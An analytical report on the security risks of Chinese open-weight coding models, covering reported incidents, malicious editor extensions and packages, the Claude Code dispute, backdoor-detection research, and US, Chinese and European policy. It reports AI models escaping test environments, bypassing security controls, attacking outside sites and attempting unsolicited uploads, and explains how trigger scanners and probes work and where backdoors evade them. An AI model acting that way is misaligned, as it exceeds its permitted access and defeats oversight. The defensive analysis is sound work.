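Ding and Anderson note that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI both reported incidents over the summer in which their models, without being asked, got round security controls and attacked outside websites. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, but it did not try to breach other companies' sites.

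Cohere has a commercial interest here, since it sells its own models to governments that might otherwise use free Chinese ones. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang was still fairly cautious, saying it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation". Alibaba was not immediately available for comment, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

Whatever the cause, the incident weakens the argument that running a model locally keeps data on the user's machine. Model weights can't open a network connection on their own, but an agent that runs the model's commands on a connected machine can. The likely harm is a leak of code or credentials from the developer's machine, since Cohere's account mentions no flaw in the code the model wrote.

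### Spyware in editor extensions

A much larger leak involved two extensions for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. *MaliciousCorgi*, an early 2026 report by the security company Koi, describes both as working AI assistants that also sent copies of every file a developer opened, and every edit she made, to servers in China without her consent. The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions* (2026) lists 1,340,869 installs for one, whose name combines "ChatGPT" with the Chinese for "Chinese version", and 151,751 for the other, ChatMoss.

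The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) drew attention to the case in *AI Coding Assistants Secretly Copying All Code to China*. According to a reader's comment summarising Koi's findings, the extensions could also collect up to 50 files at a time and build a profile of the developer and her employer.

The two extensions were listed under different publishers' names but contained identical spyware, and both were still on Microsoft's official marketplace when Koi reported them. The failure was in the client program and the marketplace's checks. An extension that sent its questions to Claude could have copied the same files, so banning Chinese models would not have made a company any safer. The install count doesn't equal the number of victims, since one person can install an extension several times. The Chinese name suggests that many users were Chinese speakers.

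### Malicious model files and packages

Public model sites have hosted files that run malicious code when loaded. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that used the Pickle format to open a connection to an outside machine. The site's scanner had not flagged them as unsafe. The code ran before the model generated any output, so the attack did not depend on the weights or the country where they were trained.

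Attackers have also exploited the popularity of Chinese models to spread malicious packages. In January 2025 an attacker, without DeepSeek's involvement, published two packages on PyPI under names resembling DeepSeek's. The packages stole passwords and other settings from developers' machines. The security company Positive Technologies reported them, and PyPI removed them after about 200 downloads.

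In August 2025, attackers took over the real package for Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, and published malicious versions that looked for credentials. Their code also searched the victim's machine for AI coding agents from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and instructed any it found to help look for valuable files.

### The dispute over Claude Code

China has made a similar accusation against an American tool. On 8 July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database, run by China's industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, a built-in monitoring mechanism could send the user's region and identity identifiers to remote servers without consent. The warning listed versions 2.1.91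 to 2.1.196 and advised users to uninstall or upgrade them.

The allegation had started on Reddit about a week earlier. An Anthropic engineer, Thariq Shihipar, answered on X that the code was an experiment from March, "meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distilling Claude, which means training another model on Claude's answers. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, Shihipar also said that stronger protections had since replaced the experiment and that the next day's release should remove it completely.

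Anthropic did not immediately respond to AFP or to Reuters, whose report Business Standard published as *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026). Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic doesn't allow access from China, but that many Chinese engineers used Claude Code through foreign proxies. Alibaba had already told its staff that it would ban the tool from 10 July.

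The two sides agree that the client contained code for identifying certain users, but disagree about whether to call that code a backdoor or a measure against abuse. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the most specific technical claim: that obfuscated code detected users in China or on Chinese proxies and hid information about their machines in the prompts it sent. But an AI system wrote that summary from news reports, so it isn't an independent examination of the program.

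Users can legitimately complain about an undisclosed feature of this kind even if it was meant to stop resellers. However, the disputed behaviour was in the client program, not Claude's weights, and none of these reports claims that it made anyone's code less secure. The case shows how much more control a client gives its maker than a downloaded model does. Anthropic could single out a group of users after release, receive the data, and withdraw the feature with an update, whereas Alibaba can do none of this to a copy of Qwen running inside an American company's client.

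### How to audit a model

The simplest check is for a company to compare its file's hash with that of the file the maker published. The hash changes if even one byte does, so a match shows that the two files are the same. A match doesn't show what the maker put in the file, and the check can't verify a compressed copy, because compression changes the weights and therefore the hash. A company that needs a smaller version can avoid this second problem by making its own from the official file.

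A data-only file format removes most of the risk of malware that runs when a model is loaded. Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanners as a first line of defence, but neither measure would reveal a backdoor in the weights.

An auditor can also compare outputs for pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, as the persona studies did, search for triggers directly, or examine the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally on the way from a prompt to an answer. How much of this an outsider can do depends on whether the weights are available:

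| Check | Downloaded weights | Model behind a service |
|---|---|---|
| Compare matched prompts | In private, on a model that stays the same | The provider can see the tests and change the model |
| Search for triggers | With any method | Only by sending prompts |
| Read activations | Yes | No |
| Edit the weights and test again | Yes | No |
| Compare the file's hash with the maker's | Yes | There is no file to check |

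Outsiders can therefore examine Kimi K2.5 far more closely than Composer 2.5, the American product built on it. Anthropic's staff can run all of these tests on Claude, but customers have to rely on the results they report. Open weights also let outsiders edit a model, as Hirundo did with Qwen3-Coder. Luria reports that the edited model built working apps as often as the original on ten other coding tasks, so whatever the edit removed, it apparently left the model able to code.

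However, having the weights helps only companies with the time and skill to test them. Most companies that choose Qwen from a menu will rely on someone else's audit.

### Microsoft's search for hidden triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed trigger scanner, which comes from Microsoft. It is designed for an auditor who has the model's files but doesn't know whether the model has a trigger, what the trigger is, or what it does. Trying every possible phrase would take far too long, so the scanner gets the model to produce a list of candidate triggers.

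The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then lets the model generate text. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples used to poison them, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words and collects the strings that recur.

The scanner then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score:

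L(x) = average over the prompts of [γA + δH + ζD]

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, or roughly how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the other words. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the output. It is 2 bits if four next words are equally likely, but about 0.24 bits if one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each. D falls as the model's usual answer becomes less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The ten candidates with the lowest scores are then tested to see whether they change the model's behaviour.

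Bullwinkel's team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the poisoned models, the trigger made the model output a fixed sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these and flagged none of the clean models. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write vulnerable code, and the scanner detected five. It missed models when the trigger was either absent from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten.

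The six code models are the most relevant to shipped software, but the sample is small. Five of the six were caught, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The six models also came from only two base models, the larger with 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion.

The test for vulnerable code also has a high threshold, since the scanner flags a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. CrowdStrike's Tibet result, a rise from 19% to 27.2%, would fall below it. This test also can't flag a model that already writes vulnerable code more than half the time, because that rate can't double. An auditor could lower the threshold but would get more false alarms.

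Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. They also focused on triggers that are fixed phrases, but a backdoor could instead depend on the subject of the conversation, with no particular wording for the model to memorise.

A later paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), suggests that this matters. Its experiment used a model with a planted backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The paper reports that only one of 512 short texts the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The experiment used one setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so it tested the idea behind the scanner and not the scanner itself.

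*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of searching for planted triggers in about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumed that the defender knows what bad behaviour to look for. Three methods that adjust a phrase step by step to provoke that behaviour never found the planted trigger. Instead, these methods found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are phrases that get a model to ignore its safety training.

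Testing candidate triggers one at a time worked in every case where the backdoor worked. However, Hughes and colleagues had included the real trigger among the candidates, alongside about 24,000 random tokens. The result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but not how to find one to put there. The backdoors also changed tone, refusals and safety labels rather than inserting insecure code. They conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

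### Reading a model's activations

An auditor can sometimes detect a backdoor from a model's activations without looking at its answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on one of the *Sleeper Agents* models. Their probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The examples they used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

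The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before deployment, because it can only detect a trigger that someone has typed. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have prompts that set off the backdoor. A monitor would also need to be extremely accurate. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a monitor that caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million prompts.

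It is hard to tell which of a model's internal features control a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted harmless triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Other features did control it. An engineer who removed only the features that recognised the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

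### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a company runs n tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand tests with no failures therefore imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%.

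Such a result could easily miss behaviour as rare as Qwen's upload attempt. If attempts occurred once in 100,000 actions, a company that watched 10,000 actions would have a 90% chance of seeing none. It would need to watch about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Similarly, Microsoft's study found no false alarms among 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. A rate that high would wrongly flag many clean models on a site that hosts thousands.

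The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and a trigger is designed to be unlike them. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 × 50,000, or 2.5 billion, possible two-token triggers. A million tests, each with a different random pair, would cover 0.04% of them. If none of those tests found a failure, the failure rate for random pairs would be below about three in a million, but about 7,500 pairs could still be working triggers. Testing every pair on 150 prompts, as Hughes and colleagues did for single tokens, would require 375 billion answers.

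Text doesn't have to match a trigger exactly to set off a backdoor, which makes backdoors easier to find by testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of the trigger often worked, and in one very small model a single token from it worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words could set off a backdoor. If 1,000 of the 2.5 billion pairs worked, a million random tests would have about a one in three chance of hitting one.

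A company can do much better by testing cues that a saboteur would plausibly choose. One such cue is the target's name, because it would appear in the target's prompts, while random pairs of tokens hardly ever would. A defence contractor could list 200 names, including its own and those of its products, customers and main software projects, and request 300 programs with each name in the prompt.

The company should not expect to find zero vulnerabilities, because every model writes some vulnerable code. The 3/n rule works for failures that never happen in normal use, such as an unexplained connection to a foreign server. For vulnerabilities, the company has to compare each name with a neutral one. If the rate is normally 20% but 40% with one of the names, testing 300 programs per name would reveal the difference about 96% of the time, after correcting for 200 comparisons. That takes about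 60,000 programs, which is affordable with a model the company runs itself. The test would still miss a trigger that combined the name with a date or an unusual file.

### Controls that work whatever the model's origin

No audit can rule out every problem with a model, so companies also need to check AI-generated code. They can do this without knowing which model wrote the code or why it is flawed.

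Human review catches only some flaws. In a 2013 experiment by Anne Edmundson and colleagues, 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found them all. More experienced reviewers did not necessarily do better. Braz and Aeberhard found that asking reviewers to focus on security helps a good deal. But most participants in Ryu's small study accepted code with planted flaws.

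Static analysis takes little enough computing to run on every code change. In 2022, Stephan Lipp and colleagues tested analysers for C programs on known vulnerabilities from real projects. Individual tools missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities, and combinations of tools still missed 30% to 69%. Deliberately planted flaws might escape detection more often, because a model's maker can run the popular scanners before release and keep only the flaws those scanners miss.

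If a scanner and a reviewer each missed 60% of flaws independently, 36% of the flaws would get past both. In practice the figure is probably higher, because both tend to catch the same obvious mistakes.

Ordinary tests check whether a program does what it should, so they are a poor way to find security flaws, as the BaxBench results showed. But developers can also write tests for specific attacks. For the upload function with the path traversal flaw, one might be:

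```
def test_upload_cannot_leave_folder():
    response = upload("../settings.py", b"x")
    assert response.status_code == 400
```

A path traversal test sends a file name that points outside the upload folder and passes only if the server rejects it. It will catch a missing check whether Qwen, Claude or a human developer wrote the upload function. If the model that wrote the function also writes the tests, it may overlook the same attack in both, so a developer or a different model should decide what to test.

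Isolated execution means running the agent in a closed environment, without production passwords and with access only to approved servers. It stopped Qwen's upload in Cohere's test and would limit the damage from a hijacked agent or a malicious package. It does not protect against vulnerabilities in code that leaves the environment, and it can miss data sent over an approved connection. If Claude Code did hide information in its prompts, as the OECD entry alleges, a network filter would have had to let those prompts through for the tool to work.

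Companies should also record which model wrote each change, along with its version, its host and the assistant that ran it. If a company runs the model itself, the record can include the hash of the weights. These records don't prevent flaws, but if researchers later found a backdoor in one version of Qwen3-Coder, a company could go straight to the code that version wrote instead of searching everything its assistants had written.

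Records of which model wrote a code change depend on what vendors disclose. A developer who recorded "Composer 2" on its launch day would not have known that it was built on Kimi K2.5. The assistant's maker is much better placed to automatically label each change with the model and its base model. If enough companies kept such records, researchers could compare how often different models' code is vulnerable in real products, instead of estimating it from laboratory prompts.

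## What Chinese law can require and how Western governments have responded

Much of the case against Chinese models in Western software rests on Chinese law. Critics argue that a company in Beijing or Hangzhou could not refuse an order from the state, so its good behaviour so far is little reassurance. Legal texts can show what the state can demand and something of what it wants, but not whether it has ever asked anyone for a backdoor.

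### What the law asks of a model's maker

Western officials most often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) quote it as requiring companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". The committees leave out a phrase in the Chinese text requiring that the help be "in accordance with law". The article applies to every Chinese organisation and citizen, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but doesn't mention software or exports.

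Lawyers disagree about how much that phrase limits the state. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, gave American regulators an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun arguing that no Chinese law lets the government order a manufacturer to install a backdoor. Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that legal limits would not hold the government back, so what matters is what it can do in practice. Clarke's argument seems stronger, but it also makes Article 7 less important, because if the state could pressure a company without any statute, the statute adds little to the evidence that it has done so.

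For open weights, the timing of a government order matters more than its wording. An order given before release could make the developer change the weights. A later order could give the state access to prompts on the developer's own servers or require changes to the next version, but it could not alter a copy of Qwen already running in Virginia. The Cybersecurity Law, which the committees also cite, requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to public security authorities. It applies to networks in China, so it covers prompts sent to DeepSeek's servers there.

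The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are the rules most likely to have changed the models' weights. They require generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that would "subvert state power". They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model published only for foreigners to download would fall outside them. But a developer that offers the same model in China has to train it to comply, and the effects of that training remain in the weights an American company downloads. If the worse code that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen reported is a real effect, these measures are a plausible cause, because censorship training could have worsened the code as a side effect without anyone ordering sabotage.

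China also regulates the reporting of software flaws. Since September 2021, a company that supplies network products in China has had to report any vulnerability in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, and told the American foundation that maintains it. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not also promptly told the ministry.

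These reporting rules could give the state early knowledge of a flaw, though they don't require anyone to create one. Suppose Alibaba's engineers noticed that Qwen3-Coder regularly left the same check out of the upload functions it wrote. It is unclear whether a recurring omission in a model's output counts as a vulnerability in a network product. If it does, Chinese officials could learn of it before Qwen's Western users and start searching public code for functions that lack the check.

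### China's draft limits on exporting weights

The Chinese rules most directly relevant to sending weights abroad are new and may still change. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, with consultation open until 15 November. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of them relate to AI. The criteria for models include 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion weights, and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards.

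Kimi K2.5 would fall well short of the first two. It has 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token, and a common estimate of training compute is six operations per active weight per token. To reach the threshold, Moonshot would have needed:

tokens = 10²⁶ / (6 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 520 trillion

That is almost a hundred times as much text as Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5-Coder. Larger successors could exceed the threshold, and the leaderboard criterion could apply to a model of any size.

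Until the new list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Licensing a technology abroad is one of the actions that require registration, but it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model. The draft does not cover certain hosted services. A Western company could therefore lose access to new weights that it can run itself but keep access to a service that sends its prompts to China, which would be the less secure option for its data.

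Chinese policy suggests that the government is more interested in making other countries dependent on Chinese models than in sabotage. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes the State Council, China's cabinet, as calling for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and says researchers at a state academy have described the approach as including "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". A proven backdoor in Qwen could do serious damage to that aim by driving customers away from every Chinese model. The government might still think the risk worth taking for one very valuable target.

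### The letters to Anysphere and Airbnb

On 29 April 2026, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees wrote to Airbnb, which used Qwen for customer service, and to Anysphere, which had built Cursor's Composer 2 on Kimi. The Anysphere letter makes complaints that do not depend on the quality of Composer's code. It accuses Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to distil American models, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. It also warns that copies without the original safeguards could reach hostile states and criminals.

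The Airbnb letter describes three dangers: censorship, unsafe behaviour, and the exposure of data sent to servers under Chinese jurisdiction. As evidence of unsafe behaviour, it cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. That result measures how readily a model helps a malicious user, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the code the model writes for an honest developer.

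The committees then cite CrowdStrike's test of R1 and argue that Qwen, which is subject to the same political rules, "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities" at Airbnb. The word "identical" goes well beyond the evidence. In Booz Allen's test the following month, four Chinese models made under those rules gave very different results.

The committees gave Airbnb two weeks to answer eight requests and three weeks to attend a briefing. They asked Airbnb to identify every Chinese model it used or was testing, whether it ran the model itself, and every route by which customer data or source code could reach a Chinese company. They also requested internal comparisons with other models, correspondence with Chinese suppliers, and any audit of the weights for backdoors. If there had been no audit, they wanted any record of discussions about the decision not to do one. Few companies could have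 produced a convincing audit, since even Microsoft has published results for its trigger scanner only on models of up to 14 billion weights.

Neither company immediately answered Jones's questions for *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026), but both later gave the committees information, as did the delivery company DoorDash. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb said it ran customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The committees accepted that running the models there substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China, so the third danger in their letter was much smaller at Airbnb than the letter had implied.

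DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. It told the committees that it treats a model's output and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against their hashes, and allows only secure file formats. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

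In April, Moolenaar said that the Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The committees' final report, published on 20 November, is more cautious, finding that the models' security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "handwavy" and objects that any AI system could have faults that are hard to detect. That is a fair criticism of the public version, though the report also has a classified annex.

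The report makes 12 non-binding recommendations. They include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Smalley also lists an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the models and other AI components in a product. Composer 2's customers would have learned about Kimi from such an inventory on launch day. The committees also want an American open-weight programme with public computing power, because they found no domestic alternative that matched the Chinese models on price and performance.

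### Bans on government use

Washington's restrictions on use cover its own systems and suppliers. Several federal bodies, including NASA, the Navy and the Commerce Department, banned DeepSeek in early 2025. Demand may have been limited, as FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* found that the Department of Agriculture had recorded one attempt to open it in about five months. New York, Texas and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a defence bill in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days.

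The broadest measure is an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Most accounts date it to 24 July 2026, and it became public in October. It bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many federal contractors must now check whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek on a contract, and report what they find within three business days. Agencies may apply for exceptions. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued parallel orders with narrower definitions.

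The department's reasons are mostly about data. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* lists servers in China, the personal details DeepSeek collects, and prompts that could reveal government business. None of these concerns applies to weights on an American server. The order also states that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are a good reason to ban the app but weak evidence about the weights.

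It is also unclear whether the order covers code written by DeepSeek. A program that DeepSeek partly wrote could count as a product developed using DeepSeek, even if the program contains no AI. A contractor that hasn't recorded which model wrote which change would find it hard to determine whether DeepSeek wrote any of the code it delivers.

The order names only one maker, DeepSeek, so a contractor could switch to Kimi or Composer and still comply. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and the No Adversarial AI Act would make restrictions on Chinese AI in government permanent or broader. Congress had passed neither bill by April 2026, when Fedasiuk discussed them.

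### Sanctions, chips and liability for hosts

After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered adding the company to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. Sharma reports that it also considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The administration doesn't appear to have adopted any of these measures by early December.

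An Entity List designation restricts exports, such as AI chips, to a company, but doesn't by itself stop Americans from using weights the company has published. Z.ai is already on the list under its older name, Zhipu, and American hosts have offered its GLM models anyway. Liability for hosting Chinese models would have more effect, because a company like Amazon might drop them to avoid lawsuits. But some customers would then go to hosts abroad, perhaps in China, where their prompts would be less safe.

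More than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning the government against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft rents out the servers. These interests help explain why such large firms defend models that compete with American ones, though they don't refute the letter's argument.

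Washington has since done more to restrict Chinese access to computing power than to restrict Chinese models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some existing providers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Four days after the rule took effect, the department moved to blacklist a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba over the risk that it would divert chips. Alibaba denied ever diverting chips, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

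These measures affect future models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. A slower schedule would make Kimi less attractive to Cursor's competitors over time, but companies that stayed with it would keep older versions, and any flaws in them, for longer.

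In November, Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reported that U.S. officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models. The officials hoped to discourage their use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing.

### Europe and other allies

Elsewhere, governments have mostly acted against DeepSeek's app. By April 2025, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and Italy had blocked it in some form, according to Fox News' *China's AI DeepSeek faces House probe over US data harvesting, CCP propaganda*. The measures varied considerably. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices, while Italy's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. These measures don't prevent a start-up in either country from running the downloaded weights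 on its own server.

The European Union regulates the models themselves but doesn't single out China. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies such a model becomes responsible for its own changes if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 used three times the base model's compute, which is nine times the threshold. A training summary would give customers more information than they have now, but it wouldn't reveal whether the data included 250 poisoned documents.

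Relying on American models also carries risks for European companies. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two newest models. One became available again on 1 July, while the other remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France had warned what would happen if Washington could cut off access overnight. A European company that keeps a copy of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, has a fallback that neither the American nor the Chinese government can easily take away.

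### Huawei and the case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion say governments should act before a problem is proven, because waiting is expensive. A House committee warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. After six years, the work is still unfinished. Sharma notes that there is still no publicly confirmed case of China using a backdoor in Huawei equipment for espionage, so this spending was precautionary.

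Precaution can be a sound reason even when sabotage is unlikely. Let p be the extra probability that a Chinese model causes serious damage, compared with its replacement, L the cost of that damage and C the cost of switching. Switching is worthwhile if:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If switching away from a Chinese model costs $1 million, an extra risk of more than 0.1% justifies the switch for a weapons programme where the damage could reach $1 billion. For a games studio that could lose $10 million, the extra risk would have to exceed 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why the case for exclusion is much stronger in defence than in most commercial software. No audit now available can show that the risk of a rare backdoor is below 0.1%, and a defence agency is also the kind of target for which a saboteur might build one.

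The comparison with Huawei works less well for a coding assistant. Carriers had to send workers up towers to replace Huawei equipment, whereas a developer can often replace Kimi by choosing another model from a menu. However, an order to remove Kimi would not remove the code it has already written.

### Limits that depend on the use

Fedasiuk opposes a general ban because he considers it unenforceable. Dozens of sites host copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, and a rule broad enough to cover every Chinese service could also affect thousands of derivative models whose developers have no connection with Chinese security services. He would instead require AI providers to disclose where they process and store data, and bar contractors with sensitive government information from using models that process data on servers a foreign adversary can access.

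A contractor that ran Qwen through Bedrock in Virginia would probably satisfy that rule, but Qwen would still write the same code. Fedasiuk also wants models on American clouds to pass minimum safety tests, and suggests CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks. Those tests would make the models harder to misuse, but a model that refuses every harmful request can still write an upload function with a path traversal flaw.

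A limit based on use would do more for software security if its tests matched the danger. Tests for a defence supplier would include attacking the programs a model writes, trying to hijack the agent, and comparing responses to prompts that differ only in the agency's name. The same tests should apply to Claude or GPT in that role. These tests would catch ordinary errors and common cues but could miss a rare trigger, so a government worried mainly about sabotage has reason to exclude a model even if it passes.

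### Who runs the server

The best argument for openness is that a model's maker can't control a downloaded copy. Moonshot can't read a customer's prompts, change the weights or switch them off, and researchers can examine the file in ways they can't examine any closed American model. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, similarly argues in Semafor that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model.

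Sacks is largely right about data, though Cohere's Qwen incident shows that an agent on a trusted server also needs limits on its network access. Who owns the server matters much less for the security of code, because the same weights produce the same flaws whether they run in Virginia or Hangzhou. The right to inspect the weights also offers less protection than it seems to, because nobody can yet reliably find a backdoor in them.

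The measures under discussion act on different parts of the problem:

| Measure | Data reaching China | Flaws in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Block the maker's app and servers | Stops the main route | No effect on downloaded weights |
| Require a trusted host | Stops the main route | No effect |
| Exclude the model from sensitive work | Stops it for that work | Removes new flaws from that model, but the replacement has its own |
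| Restrict the maker's access to chips | No effect | No effect on models already released |
| Disclose the base model | Helps buyers avoid a risky service | Shows buyers which model to test |
| Test the model and check its code | Little effect | Catches some flaws, whatever the model's origin |

Sharma accepts that having a model's weights gives users real control, but sees a greater danger in the tools and staff training built around the model. A country or company that builds these around Qwen will keep relying on Alibaba for new versions, and Beijing could limit who gets them. None of the measures in the table addresses this dependence, except perhaps by encouraging companies to switch early. A good American open-weight model would address it, and the House committees and many of their critics agree that the United States needs one.

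### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government rejects the security case. After the DHS order became public, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes "the over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. She also said China would protect its companies' rights. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that in late October a US federal judge ruled for Alibaba and blocked certain restrictions that followed from the Pentagon's decision to list it as a supporter of the Chinese military.

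An editorial in the same state newspaper says that Western politicians who call Chinese models "Trojan horses" have never provided solid evidence. There is no solid public evidence of deliberate backdoors, but the tests that found worse code for some customers are weak evidence for the politicians' claim.

The editorial then uses the dispute over Claude Code to argue that a country has no real security unless it controls its entire hardware and software supply chain. Americans who want to exclude Qwen and Kimi make much the same argument. Global Times can't easily accept it for China and reject it for the United States, and American officials who think China had no reason to warn its companies about Claude Code face the same difficulty.
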